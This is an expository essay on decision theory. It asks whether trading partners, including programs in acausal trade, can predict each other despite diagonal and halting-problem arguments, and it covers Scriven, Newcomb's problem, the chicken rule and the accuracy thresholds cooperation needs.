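Since the mid-twentieth century, philosophers have argued about an agent much like the diagonal program, usually with people in mind. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls an agent contrapredictive if falsifying a forecast is worth more to her than the difference between her best and worst options. Suppose her two options are worth 10 and 4 to her when correctly predicted. She is contrapredictive if falsifying the forecast is worth more than 6, because she then prefers the worse option whenever the better one is forecast.

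Scriven assumes that this agent chooses rationally, knows what information the predictor has about her, and has time to work out its consequences before choosing. Suppose that information correctly implied that she would choose a certain option. She could draw the same inference and would then choose something else, which contradicts the supposition. So the predictor's information either implies nothing about her choice or implies something false.

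Keeping the forecast secret makes no difference, because she has worked it out for herself. In Scriven's words, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." This makes his argument relevant to acausal trade, because a partner in another universe can never hear your forecast but might reconstruct it.

Scriven considered the objection that an outsider watching both parties could predict everything. He replied that this is possible only if the agent is not also trying to defy the outsider, or does not know what the outsider knows. He also noted that an agent with n options can defy at most n − 1 predictors at once. With two options she can defy only one, because if one predictor says "cooperate" and another says "defect", one of them will be right.

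He compared his result with Kurt Gödel's theorem that certain formal systems always leave some formula unprovable, however much one strengthens them. Likewise, whenever the predictor learns more, some new predictions become possible and others become impossible. The same pattern appears when one repairs a predictor and then builds a new diagonal program that the repaired version fails to predict.

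### Who has time to finish

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that Scriven had relied on a hidden premise. They accepted that the agent could defeat a predictor by duplicating its calculation. But a predictor's failure shows that someone is unpredictable in principle only if the predictor had enough time to finish its calculation. Scriven's argument therefore requires that the predictor and the agent each have enough time to finish calculating against the other. Lewis and Richardson called this the Compatibility Premise and found no reason to believe it.

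The amount of calculation each side needs depends on how much the other does. If the predictor can do 2,000 steps and the agent 1,000, the agent may run out of steps before she has duplicated the forecast. She must then choose in some other way, and the predictor has enough steps to work out what she will choose. If the agent has 2,000 steps and the predictor 1,000, the predictor runs out and can only guess. Scriven's argument requires a pair of step limits that lets both finish, and there may be no such pair.

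Lewis and Richardson think that ordinary language hides the gap in Scriven's argument. A predictor can in principle do enough calculation to finish against any given agent, and an agent can in principle do enough to finish against any given predictor. "Both can in principle do enough" seems to sum up these two true statements, but it can also mean that both can finish *against each other*. In a note, they put the point in terms of quantifiers. Scriven's reasoning shows that for any predictor there is some agent it cannot predict. He wanted an agent whom no predictor could predict, and for that he needed the premise that both can finish against each other.

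They gave no independent argument that the premise is false, saying only that it would lead to Scriven's conclusion. The regress of mutual simulation is such an argument when each side has to run the other to the end, because then they cannot both finish. The premise may still be true when one side uses a shortcut.

The diagonal program is not a counterexample to Lewis and Richardson, even though G and P both finish and P is wrong. P finishes only because it answers without following G's calculation all the way through. Its error comes from calculating too little, and a predictor with more time could follow G to the end and predict it correctly.

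Scriven might instead suppose that the agent can calculate without limit and postpones her choice until she has duplicated the forecast. Lewis and Richardson reply that if such an agent is possible, so is a predictor without limits, and that neither would ever stop calculating unless the Compatibility Premise is true. They would grant an agent any finite limit, however high, but not an endless calculation. An idealized trade between parties with unlimited computing power faces the same difficulty, and raising the limit does not remove it.

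### Whether the agent has to learn the forecast

Later philosophers have disagreed about the source of the paradox. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, illustrates it with a superintelligent predictor and a box with a red and a blue lamp. The predictor must forecast which lamp will be on at noon and record its forecast at 11:59 by pressing a red or blue button. A simple circuit then lights the other lamp. The predictor cannot press the right button, even though it knows every physical law and how the circuit works.

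According to Takács, the philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers hold that such a paradox arises only if the predictor is part of the same physical universe as the agent, the agent learns the forecast, and the agent then acts against it. A predictor outside the universe would face no paradox, because its forecast could not reach the agent.

If this is right, acausal trade is safe from the paradox by definition, since no forecast passes between the parties.

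Victor Gijsbers disagrees. According to Takács, Gijsbers thinks the paradox has the same structure as Turing's proof about the halting problem. If the agent's universe can carry out the calculation that yields the forecast, an agent there can run it and do the opposite, without receiving any message. A predictor outside the universe that uses the same calculation fails just as one inside it does. The lack of causal contact between two traders therefore does not protect their predictions from this failure.

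In a 2024 reply, Rummens rejects the link with Turing's proof. According to Takács, Rummens regards the proof as a formal construction with no bearing on physical agents, and insists that a prediction is a physical event that happens at a particular time. Takács sides with Gijsbers and traces the paradox to self-prediction, since someone who learns a forecast of her own choice gains new information that may change the choice.

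Gijsbers has the stronger argument for programs with unlimited time, because the diagonal program needs only a copy of its predictor's text and receives no message from the predictor. But his diagnosis doesn't remove Lewis and Richardson's objection to Scriven. A partner that could run your calculation in principle may still lack the time, and then it cannot act against your forecast.

Takács also overstates the result when she writes that Turing's proof shows no deterministic system can ever be predicted. The proof shows only that no single method can predict every deterministic system. Elsewhere she accepts that a predictor may be right about another, completely independent agent.

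### Predicting somebody else

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* bases its reply to all such arguments on this last point, using the example of Alice, who makes a sealed prediction about Bob. She needs only slightly more computing power than he has to predict him. She can also prove afterwards that she made the forecast beforehand, for instance by sending it to him encrypted and withholding the key until he has acted.

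Scriven's agent would discover the secret prediction by redoing the calculation. If Alice has more computing power than Bob, he may be unable to do that in time, so her advantage lets her both predict him and keep her forecast secret. Lloyd gives an everyday example. For years he studied the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, feeling each time that anything was possible, and then ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order.

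A woman who knows her husband's habits can predict what he will order at a restaurant without simulating his brain. The impossibility results do not rule out this kind of prediction, including predictions about trading partners. They also do not establish whether any actual partner would try to defy a forecast.

However, if Alice predicts Bob by outcomputing him, he cannot predict her in the same way. The reply therefore does not show that the idealized trade is possible, because that trade requires exact prediction both ways. A trade requires less if only one side predicts the other, or if the parties rely on something other than simulation.

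| Result | What it assumes | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagonal program** | The predictor always answers, and an agent can run it on the agent's own text | A predictor that is right about every program | Being right about a given agent; answering only when sure |
| **Rice's theorem** | Partners may be any programs, with no deadline, and the test always answers | A test that separates all cooperators from all other programs | Checking a partner's text; tests that turn away some cooperators; partners with a deadline |
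| **Time hierarchy theorem** | One general method must handle every program that meets a time limit | Always being significantly faster than the programs themselves | Running a partner with somewhat more time; shortcuts for particular partners |
| **Regress of mutual simulation** | Each agent runs the other step by step to the end | Both agents finishing | One agent running the other; reasoning about a partner without running it |
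| **Scriven's argument** | The agent wants to falsify forecasts, knows the predictor's information and has time to use it | Correctly inferring that agent's choice | Predicting an agent who lacks the motive, the information or the time |

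## Asking whether a trading partner would defy prediction

Every predictor that always answers has a diagonal program that defies it, but most programs don't defy it. An agent that cooperates with everybody, for instance, ignores forecasts. The proofs don't show that anyone you would want to trade with resembles a diagonal program. Whether a trader does depends on whether it would have a reason to behave like one.

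### The temptation to cheat

Defenders of the strong reading can answer that every trader has such a reason. Suppose you work out that your partner in the dilemma will pay because it forecasts that you will. Causal decision theory then recommends not paying, since that leaves you with 3 instead of 2, and so you do the opposite of what your partner forecast. On this view, any clever trader behaves like the diagonal program once it learns that the other side will pay.

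The temptation to cheat explains why the diagonal program defects when the forecast is "cooperate", but not why it cooperates when the forecast is "defect". A cheat is better off defecting whatever she expects, so she always defects, and a predictor that outputs "defect" is right about her. The halting problem isn't the reason nobody can trade with her.

An agent who knows the forecast before choosing can respond to it in four ways:

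| Response to "cooperate" | Response to "defect" | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | "cooperate" |
| defect | defect | "defect" |
| cooperate | defect | either |
| defect | cooperate | neither |

Only the contrary agent in the last row makes every forecast false. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, makes the same point about a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. If you take both boxes when you see the million and only one when you see box B is empty, no predictor can be right about you. If you do the reverse, the predictor is right whatever it forecasts. The strong reading therefore needs a trader with a reason to defy every forecast.

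### The forum debate over Newcomb's problem

Some forum users have concluded that Newcomb's problem is incoherent because an agent could do the opposite of whatever is predicted. In the discussion *Newcomb's Problem*, a commenter compared the predictor to a program that solves the halting problem and thought the same contradiction ruled out both.

Another version of the argument uses a related puzzle in which the predictor flips a coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The contrary agent runs the predictor on itself and, on tails, does the opposite of what the predictor predicts.

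An agent like this could exist, and no predictor could be right about it, but nobody who wanted money would choose to be like it. If the coin lands on tails and the predictor expects a refusal, the agent pays $100 and gains nothing. Someone who reliably pays averages $4,950 a game, which is half of $10,000 minus half of $100.

*Breaking Newcomb's Problem with Non-Halting states* (Slimepriestess, 2022) describes an agent, Marion, with a better motive for defying prediction. If she predicts that box B is full, she takes both boxes to win $1,001,000. If she predicts that B is empty, she takes only B, because the predictor will have foreseen this and filled it. But if B is full, she wants both boxes, so the predictor will have left B empty, and so on. Slimepriestess argues that if Marion and the predictor are equally good at predicting, this reasoning never halts and neither can predict the other.

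Marion keeps reversing her choice because she switches between decision theories. When she thinks B is full, she treats its contents as fixed, as a causal decision theorist would, but when she thinks B is empty, she treats them as depending on her choice, as a functional decision theorist would. Someone who used either theory throughout would reach an answer that a predictor could foresee.

Slimepriestess repairs Marion with a third rule: if the reasoning never halts, take only box B. The repaired Marion wins the million. She also does well as a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A driver who is very good at reading people will rescue her only if he foresees that she will pay him $100 afterwards. The original Marion loops here too, but the repaired one gets home and pays. Commenters pointed out that Marion can't always recognize an endless loop, but could use a time limit instead.

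A third commenter supposed that Marion and the predictor search for proofs instead of simulating each other. Marion takes both boxes if she can prove that B is full, and otherwise takes only B. The predictor fills B if it can prove that she will take only B. The commenter was unsure of the mathematics but suspected that neither would find a proof.

If Marion and the predictor use the same axioms, the predictor can't prove that she takes only B. It would have to prove that her own search for a proof fails. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that any search fails amounts to proving that the system is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The predictor therefore leaves B empty. Marion can't prove that B is full, so she takes B alone and gets nothing, while someone who always takes both boxes would get $1,000.

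Slimepriestess ends by conjecturing that some decision theory could reliably win $1,001,000. No decision theory can do this against an accurate predictor, because an agent wins that amount only when the prediction is wrong.

A commenter on Slimepriestess's post objected that Newcomb's problem assumes you are predictable, so someone who can foil the predictor is an exception to it. This objection keeps Newcomb's problem coherent, as does the usual reply that the predictor has to handle only one agent. It helps acausal trade less, because although we can stipulate in a puzzle that the chooser is predictable, a trader needs some reason to believe it of a partner.

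### Why a trader would want to be predictable

One reason not to defy prediction is that contrary agents miss out on trades. A forum commenter suggested a predictor that fills box B only if it predicts that you will take B alone. It leaves B empty if it predicts that you will take both or if it cannot tell. Such a predictor escapes the diagonal proof because it doesn't have to predict what every agent will do.

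Suppose your partner in the dilemma follows the same policy. It spends a fixed time trying to establish that you will pay, pays if it succeeds, and otherwise keeps its 1. You get 2 if you predictably pay and 0 if you predictably don't. A contrary agent also gets 0 at best, because the partner never establishes that it will pay. To get 3, you would have to keep your 1 after the partner had forecast that you would pay, and this partner is never wrong when it makes that forecast.

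A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still defect when the time comes, because her choice cannot change the forecast her partner has already made. But the partner will have predicted that defection, so if she could choose beforehand what kind of agent to be, she would choose to be a predictable cooperator.

In Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor follows a similar policy and leaves box B empty if you decide at random. Neal thinks this restriction is unmotivated, and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberations involve logarithms. In a trade, the restriction has an obvious motive, because cooperating with an unpredictable partner is risky.

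*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies how much a player gains by being easy to predict. In its main example, Alice can lend Bob $100,000, which he would use to make a $40,000 profit. Bob acts through a robot that either splits the profit equally or steals the loan. If Alice cannot predict the robot, Bob does best with one that steals, so she refuses to lend and neither gains anything.

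Suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to find out what the robot will do. If Bob were always honest, she would save the $2,000 and trust him, and then he would be tempted to steal. With these figures, neither can do better by changing strategy when Alice checks four times in five and Bob sends a robot that steals one time in fifty. Alice then gains $17,600 on average and Bob $20,000. Bob therefore has a reason to make his robot easy to analyze, or even to pay part of the cost of analyzing it.

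The incentive is weaker if the robot can randomize in a way that Alice cannot foresee, so that she learns only its odds of stealing. She would still trust a robot that is honest 99 per cent of the time, so Bob has no reason to send one that is always honest. Since he wants to cheat her as often as she will tolerate, he can lower the rate to about 84 per cent, where trusting the robot is barely worthwhile for her. Her expected profit then no longer covers the $2,000, so she stops checking and refuses the loan, as she did at the start.

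Bob can also give Alice the robot's specification, which nobody can do across universes. Others can predict an acausal trader only if it is simple or reasons in a way they can reconstruct.

### Hiding the forecast

Another reply in the threads is that a predictor can protect itself by keeping its forecast secret, since the diagonal program needs the forecast as an input. The opaque box in Newcomb's problem hides the forecast in this way. But as Scriven pointed out, an agent that can redo the calculation can work out the result itself. Secrecy works only if the agent also lacks the predictor's method, its data or the time to use them.

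Neal illustrates this with a story by three other authors about an oracle called Cassandra, whose forecasts are right 99 per cent of the time. Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant is one, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can deduce that box B is empty. Neal concludes that she isn't facing Newcomb's problem, because the problem requires that, given her choice, nothing she knows should affect how likely the forecast is to be right.

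The contestant takes both boxes, just as Cassandra forecast, so working out a forecast does not by itself lead anyone to defy it. But it removes the evidential reason to take one box, because she can no longer learn anything about what is in B from her choice. In a trade, this would reduce *d* to zero.

Neal then changes the story so that the contestant has just begun her studies and hasn't heard what the other students think. If she considers herself typical of them, her own choice is evidence of what most of them would do, and so of the forecast. This works because the data is hidden from her, even though she knows Cassandra's method.

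In acausal trade, each party is supposed to work out how the other thinks, so hiding is harder. You have to know enough about your partner to see that it would reward cooperation, but if you can deduce that it *will* cooperate, the temptation to cheat returns. You can avoid this by knowing only that if you cooperate, your partner will have foreseen it and will cooperate too. You can know this without knowing whether your partner will cooperate.

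Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, tries to arrange this for Newcomb's problem. His agent takes both boxes if it infers that the predictor has decided on one-boxing. When a reader asked whether the predictor wouldn't then predict that the agent takes both, Nesov answered that the agent is not supposed to have time to infer the predictor's decision. It should still be able to infer that the decision will be favorable if it takes one box.

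An agent can also learn the forecast from its own plans. Neal imagines that half of participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and that the predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly. It forecasts the more likely choice for each participant and is right 80 per cent of the time. If you know you are in the 0.8 group, you can be sure that B contains the million, even though the box is opaque. Similarly, a trader who is certain that she will cooperate, and that her partner predicts her well, already knows that the partner will cooperate.

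### The chicken rule

An agent that cannot predict itself avoids this problem. Under the chicken rule, an agent does the opposite of any prediction it derives about itself. Nesov's earlier wording was "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

The rule was meant to fix a fault in agents that make decisions by searching for proofs. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, illustrates the fault with an agent that can take either $5 or $10. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take this, I will get that". In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Suppose the agent proves that it will take the $5. It can then prove "if I take the $10, I will get nothing", because it won't take the $10. So it takes the $5, which makes what it first proved true.

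Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, uses the chicken rule in an agent that knows its own program and the whole program of the universe it lives in. The agent also has an oracle that can tell it whether a proof of any given statement exists. It decides in three steps:

1. If there is a proof that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once.
2. For each action, it finds an amount of money that it can prove it would receive if it took that action.
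3. It takes the action with the highest amount.

Under step 1, the agent takes any action it can prove it will not take. Such a proof would have a false conclusion, which is impossible in a sound proof system. The agent therefore never acts on step 1, and it can never prove in advance that it will not take an action.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can prove from the universe's program alone that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. It cannot also prove that taking one box yields a different amount, such as $42, because it could then combine the two results to prove that it doesn't take one box. So it takes one box and gets the $1,000,000.

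Slepnev's agent resembles the diagonal program, but it defies only its own predictions. An outsider who follows the argument above can correctly predict that it will take one box. So a trader could follow the chicken rule and its partners could still rely on it completely.

The result falls short of a working trade, partly because no ordinary program can have the oracle. Slepnev's proof covers a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents, but a participant in the discussion below his post called the case of unequal payoffs very difficult and said there was no way even to start on it. Parties who want different things will often face unequal payoffs.

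Benson-Tilsen has other reservations about the rule. It makes the agent deliberately sabotage its own self-knowledge, the agent might delete it if it could, and it is hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. Yet he proves that, for a simple class of agents who know the order in which they search for proofs, a search strategy equivalent to the chicken rule is the only one that guarantees the best available action.

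A later post, *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, raises an objection that matters more for trade. The rule stops an agent from proving what it will do, but not from proving facts correlated with its choice, such as a trading partner's forecast of it. Suppose an agent that will take the $5 can prove, from brain scans and the workings of a predictor, that the predictor will forecast "$5". Taking the $10 would then imply that the predictor also forecasts "$10", which is a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent can again "prove" that taking the $10 would yield nothing.

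### Games that reward unpredictability

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. If your opponent can predict your coin, you lose every time, but if you choose at random, you win half the time. Kovařík and colleagues make the same point about rock-paper-scissors. Alice gains no advantage from learning only that a robot picks each move with probability 1/3, but she always wins if she can predict its exact move.

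The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a case in which Death predicts where you will go and waits for you there. You can pay for a randomizing device, which gives you a chance of surviving if Death can't predict its result. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* defends causal decision theory against the charge that it gives the wrong advice in this case.

Nobody would trade in these games, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Bargaining and threats matter more, because they can arise inside a trade that benefits both sides. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. *Modal Chicken* models the drivers as formulas of arithmetic. SwerveBot always swerves, NerveBot never does, and CarefulBot is meant to swerve only if its opponent won't. CarefulBot drives straight against SwerveBot and swerves against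 NerveBot.

SwerveBot would do better if CarefulBot could not predict its swerve, whereas NerveBot benefits when CarefulBot predicts it correctly. A forum commenter argued that a human should refuse to swerve against a far more powerful reasoner, because the reasoner would foresee this and give way. With threats, similarly, a bluff succeeds only if the target can't predict that it is a bluff, and a target who predictably gives in invites more threats.

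The same conflict arises when two parties have to agree on terms. If a trade would create 10 units of value to divide, and your partner can work out that you would accept 1 rather than nothing, it will offer you 1. You want your partner to be certain that you will keep your side of a bargain, but not to know the worst one you would accept. Oesterheld's three cake players face this problem, since infinitely many divisions would leave them all better off. The incentive to be predictable is therefore strongest where the terms are already fixed, as in the dilemma.

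A partner who can predict only some things about you may suit you better than one who can predict everything. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games where the predicted player needs privacy, the players do better overall if the predictor can learn only the odds of each move, not the move itself.

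## Working out how accurate the prediction has to be

A partner that tries to predict you will sometimes get you wrong, even if you want to be predictable. It may run out of time, or you may reason in a way it did not expect. Whether a trade is still worth making despite these mistakes depends on how often they happen and how much you stand to gain.

### The break-even accuracy

Suppose cooperating lowers your payoff by *c* and raises your partner's by *b*, and your partner can cooperate with you on the same terms. Your partner cooperates exactly when it predicts that you will. Its prediction is right with probability *p*, whichever choice you make.

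- If you cooperate, your partner foresees it with probability *p*, so you expect *pb* − *c*.
- If you defect, your partner wrongly expects cooperation with probability 1 − *p*, so you expect (1 − *p*)*b*.

Cooperating is better when *pb* − *c* > (1 − *p*)*b*, which simplifies to (2*p* − 1)*b* > *c*.

In the dilemma, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, so 2*p* − 1 must exceed 1/3 and *p* must exceed 2/3. At *p* = 0.6, you expect 0.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. At *p* = 0.75, you expect 1.25 from cooperating and 0.75 from defecting.

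Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with a cost of $1,000 and a benefit of $1 million, so an accuracy just above 0.5005 was enough there. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives the general rule that the average reliability of the prediction, as the chooser estimates it, must exceed (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. In a trade, *r* corresponds to *c*/*b*.

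| Benefit divided by cost | Accuracy must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 83.3% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 66.7% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 50.05% |

Only a trade with almost nothing to gain needs near-perfect prediction. But the ratio *r* has to compare values, not amounts of money. Lewis notes that *r* may be somewhat higher than 0.001 in Newcomb's problem, because a second half-million usually matters less to people than the first.

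### Dependence without prediction

So far *p* has been the same for cooperators and defectors, but a predictor may be better at recognizing one than the other. Suppose it recognizes cooperators with probability *p*₁ and defectors with probability *p*₂. Your partner then cooperates with probability *p*₁ if you cooperate and 1 − *p*₂ if you defect. The difference between these is the dependence, so *d* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1, and cooperating pays when

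*d* > *c*/*b*.

With equal accuracies, *d* is 2*p* − 1 and the condition is the one derived above.

Both accuracies matter. Suppose a cautious partner never mistakes a defector for a cooperator but recognizes only 40 per cent of cooperators. Then *d* = 0.4, which is more than 1/3, so you should cooperate even though your partner will probably fail to recognize you. Your expected payoff is 0.2 from cooperating and 0 from defecting. Rice's theorem does not rule out cautious tests of this kind.

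The opposite case is a predictor that always forecasts "cooperate" in a population where 95 per cent of people cooperate. It is right 95 per cent of the time, yet *d* is zero because it would have made the same forecast if you had defected.

The condition also covers partners who make no predictions. Lewis rewrites the prisoner's dilemma so that each of two prisoners may take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. Each prisoner then faces Newcomb's choice, with the other prisoner's decision in place of the forecast. The comparison requires only that somebody could have used one decision to predict the other. Lewis thinks even a poor replica of you may have some predictive power. Two people may decide alike because they are both rational or because they are prone to the same irrationality.

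Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* ("ECL" is evidential cooperation in large worlds) models such likeness as a probability, *d*, that your partner makes the same choice as you. Otherwise, the partner acts independently. If *d* is 40 per cent, cooperating in the dilemma gives you a better expected result whether the partner is generous or selfish the rest of the time, because its independent behaviour is the same whatever you do.

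The same condition applies to your partner, whose figures may differ from yours if the two of you are unequal.

### Partners who do not respond

You may not know whether your partner's choice depends on yours. Let *q* be the share of possible partners whose choice does not. For them *d* is zero, and for the rest it is 2*p* − 1, so the average is (1 − *q*)(2*p* − 1). Cooperating is the better choice when this average is greater than *c*/*b*.

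With *p* = 0.95 and the payoffs of the dilemma, the condition is (1 − *q*) × 0.9 > 1/3, which holds when *q* is below about 63 per cent.

| Accuracy with responsive partners | Cooperating pays until the unresponsive share reaches |
|---|---|
| 70% | 16.7% |
| 80% | 44.4% |
| 90% | 58.3% |
| 95% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 66.7% |

Making the predictor perfect instead of 95 per cent accurate raises the limit by less than four percentage points, so finding out whether a partner responds at all may be more useful than improving an already good prediction.

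The advantage of cooperating is the same whether unresponsive partners always cooperate or always defect. Suppose half of all partners are unresponsive. If they always defect, you expect 0.425 from cooperating and 0.075 from defecting. If they always cooperate, both figures rise by 1.5, so the gap stays at 0.35. A partner that doesn't exist counts as one that always defects, so *q* can include your doubts about whether you have a partner at all.

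Contrary partners do more harm because their *d* is negative. If everyone predicts with 95 per cent accuracy and all the other partners respond normally, cooperating stops being worthwhile once about 31 per cent of partners are contrary.

### Many partners at once

With many partners, even a weak dependence can make cooperation worthwhile. In Oesterheld's twenty-player game, a player who sends C gives up $5, and each of the other nineteen gets $2. If *d* is the same for all nineteen, cooperating pays when 19 × 2 × *d* > 5, so *d* only has to exceed about 0.13.

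This calculation assumes that nobody else shares your goals. Nguyen and Aldred, in *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, consider the case where some agents do. If you keep your resources for your own cause, agents with the same cause who reason as you do will tend to keep theirs for it too, which benefits you. In a very large population, such effects outweigh whatever you gain directly. The best choice then depends on how strongly your choice is connected with the choices of agents who have other values, relative to its connection with the choices of agents who share yours. Halving both connections would leave the best choice unchanged.

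Finnveden works through an example using figures he calls terrible. You can either benefit your own values by *x* or benefit a randomly chosen civilization by 1. He guesses that you would value the benefit to the other civilization at 18 per cent of an equal benefit to your own values, because some civilizations want similar things. Without any dependence, you should help the other civilization only if *x* is below 0.18. If your dependence with civilizations that don't share your values is a third as strong as with those that do, his formula raises the limit to about 0.45.

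### Probability when nothing is random

If you and your partner are both deterministic programs, neither choice is a matter of chance, so it may seem odd to give your partner's cooperation a probability of 0.7.

The probability describes ignorance about the result of a computation. Before you work out whether 8,633 is prime, you might reasonably give it an even chance, although the answer is already fixed (it is not prime, because it equals 89 × 97). Now suppose that two calculators run the same correct test for primes on 8,633. You would give each an even chance of displaying "prime", but if you saw one display it, you would be certain that the other would too. For you, *d* between the two displays is 1, even though both were always going to display "not prime".

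Oesterheld describes deterministic copies as choosing between a world in which their shared procedure returns C and one in which it returns D. Only one of these worlds is consistent with how the procedure works, but the copies don't know which until they have finished deciding.

Someone who had already computed her partner's choice would have a *d* of zero, like the player who heard the postal worker's forecast. Being certain of your own choice causes a different problem. Calculating the probability that your partner cooperates given that you defect requires dividing by the probability that you defect. If you are certain that you will cooperate, that probability is zero and the result is undefined. The chicken rule guards against a similar problem in agents that search for proofs.

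Evidential and functional decision theorists agree that *d* matters but calculate it differently. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* traces most disagreements between decision theories to how they calculate the probability of an outcome given an act. In its voting example, you could suppose that if you stayed at home, only your vote would be missing, or that everyone sufficiently similar to you would stay at home too.

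An evidential theorist uses the ordinary conditional probabilities that your partner cooperates given that you cooperate, and given that you defect. A functional theorist supposes that your decision procedure returns "cooperate", then that it returns "defect", and in each case changes only what depends on its output.

The two methods usually give the same *d* for exact copies but can give different values when something else connects the choices. Suppose your partner reads your genes and cooperates if you carry a particular gene, which 80 per cent of cooperators and 30 per cent of defectors carry. If you don't know whether you carry it, the evidential *d* is 0.5, which is enough for you to cooperate in the dilemma. The functional *d* is 0, because your genes don't depend on what your procedure returns.

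Evidential theorists often reply that a gene like this would work by making you feel generous. Once you had noticed the feeling, you would learn little more about your genes from your choice, so *d* would fall towards zero for evidential theorists too. Functional theorists face another difficulty because at least one of the outputs they suppose is impossible, and nobody has a settled method for working out what would follow if a fixed computation had a different result.

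### Two objections to the calculation

A causal decision theorist rejects the threshold. She gives her partner the same probability of cooperating whatever she does, so she calculates that defecting is better by *c* for every value of *p*.

Lewis takes this view. He would defect no matter how alike the two prisoners were or how certain they were of deciding alike, and for the same reason he would take both boxes no matter how reliable the predictor was. Below his threshold, both views of rationality recommend defecting, and at the threshold they start to disagree. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* likewise concludes that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox. The calculation therefore can't persuade anyone who rejects the reasons premise.

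The other objection, which applies even if you accept that premise, is that a predictor's accuracy for you may differ from its average accuracy. A predictor that is right about 95 per cent of people might always be right about the 90 per cent who are easy to predict and no better than chance about the rest. If you are hard to predict, its forecast of you has a *d* of zero, and its record with everyone else gives you no reason to cooperate.

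In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson gives an example of how your choice in Newcomb's problem could be hard to predict. You remember being scolded at summer camp for hiding sweets, count the letters in a few words from the memory, get 27, and take one box because 27 is odd. Statistics about how people generally choose would be useless for predicting this. Aaronson argues that anyone who could reliably predict it could predict anything else about you, and would in effect be running a copy of you.

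Most people don't choose by counting letters. One of Aaronson's readers pointed out that if his argument for taking one box became famous, a predictor might only need to check whether you knew it and accepted it. Choosing for a well-known reason makes you easier to predict, so you may be one of the easy cases.

The relevant accuracy is therefore your estimate of how accurately the predictor would predict someone who reasons as you are reasoning now. If you have thought much harder about prediction than most people, the predictor's record with them may not be a good guide to how well it would predict you.

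### Accuracy and the impossibility results

None of the impossibility results rules out predictions that are 95 per cent accurate. The diagonal argument, Rice's theorem and the time hierarchy theorem rule out methods that are right about every program of some kind, but the dilemma allows for errors in almost a third of cases. The theorem about distinguishable computers rules out two computers each predicting the other infallibly, and an agent can escape the regress of mutual simulation by stopping early and guessing.

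Scriven's agent would defy a probable forecast as readily as a certain one, so allowing for errors doesn't make her predictable. But the calculation can include agents like her as a share of possible partners.

The theorems are equally consistent with a predictor that never does better than chance on the partners you might meet. They do not settle what fraction of programs a given predictor gets wrong. You can add any number of idle instructions to its diagonal program without changing the program's choice, so the predictor gets infinitely many programs wrong. An accuracy figure is meaningful only given a view about which partners are likely. If you thought there was a 40 per cent chance that your partner was one of these programs, you could expect at most 60 per cent accuracy, which is too low for the dilemma.

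Evidence that a partner reaches the threshold must therefore come from facts about the partner. Lewis thought an ordinary fellow prisoner might well be reliable enough when a million is at stake against a thousand, but he offered no measurements. Oesterheld doubts that real people's decision procedures are often as similar as his thought experiments assume. If he received a letter like Hofstadter's, he would cooperate in some circumstances, but he would not think his own decision settled the other recipients' decisions with near certainty.

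## Replacing yes-or-no predictions with probabilities

A diagonal program does the opposite of what is predicted. If the predictor outputs a probability instead, such as "70 per cent likely to cooperate", the program has no single predicted move to contradict. Trade does not need certainty, so probabilities could be enough. But two traders have to predict each other, and what A should believe about B depends on what B believes about A, so probabilities help only if both traders' beliefs can be correct at once.

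Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use matching pennies to show why two players cannot both be certain of each other's moves. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each can work out the other's move from its code. If the player who wants the coins to match is going to show heads, her opponent foresees it and shows tails. But she foresees that too, so she shows tails, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming tails leads to a similar contradiction. They quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who said that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game.

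Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting players randomize. If both players show heads with probability 1/2, each can forecast the other's odds correctly, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. This shows that consistent forecasts exist in one game, but doesn't explain how players who don't initially know each other's strategies would arrive at them.

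### Players who cannot learn to predict each other

Players can learn by watching each other. A Bayesian player starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each strategy the other player might be using. It raises the probability of strategies that fit the moves it sees and always makes the move with the best expected results.

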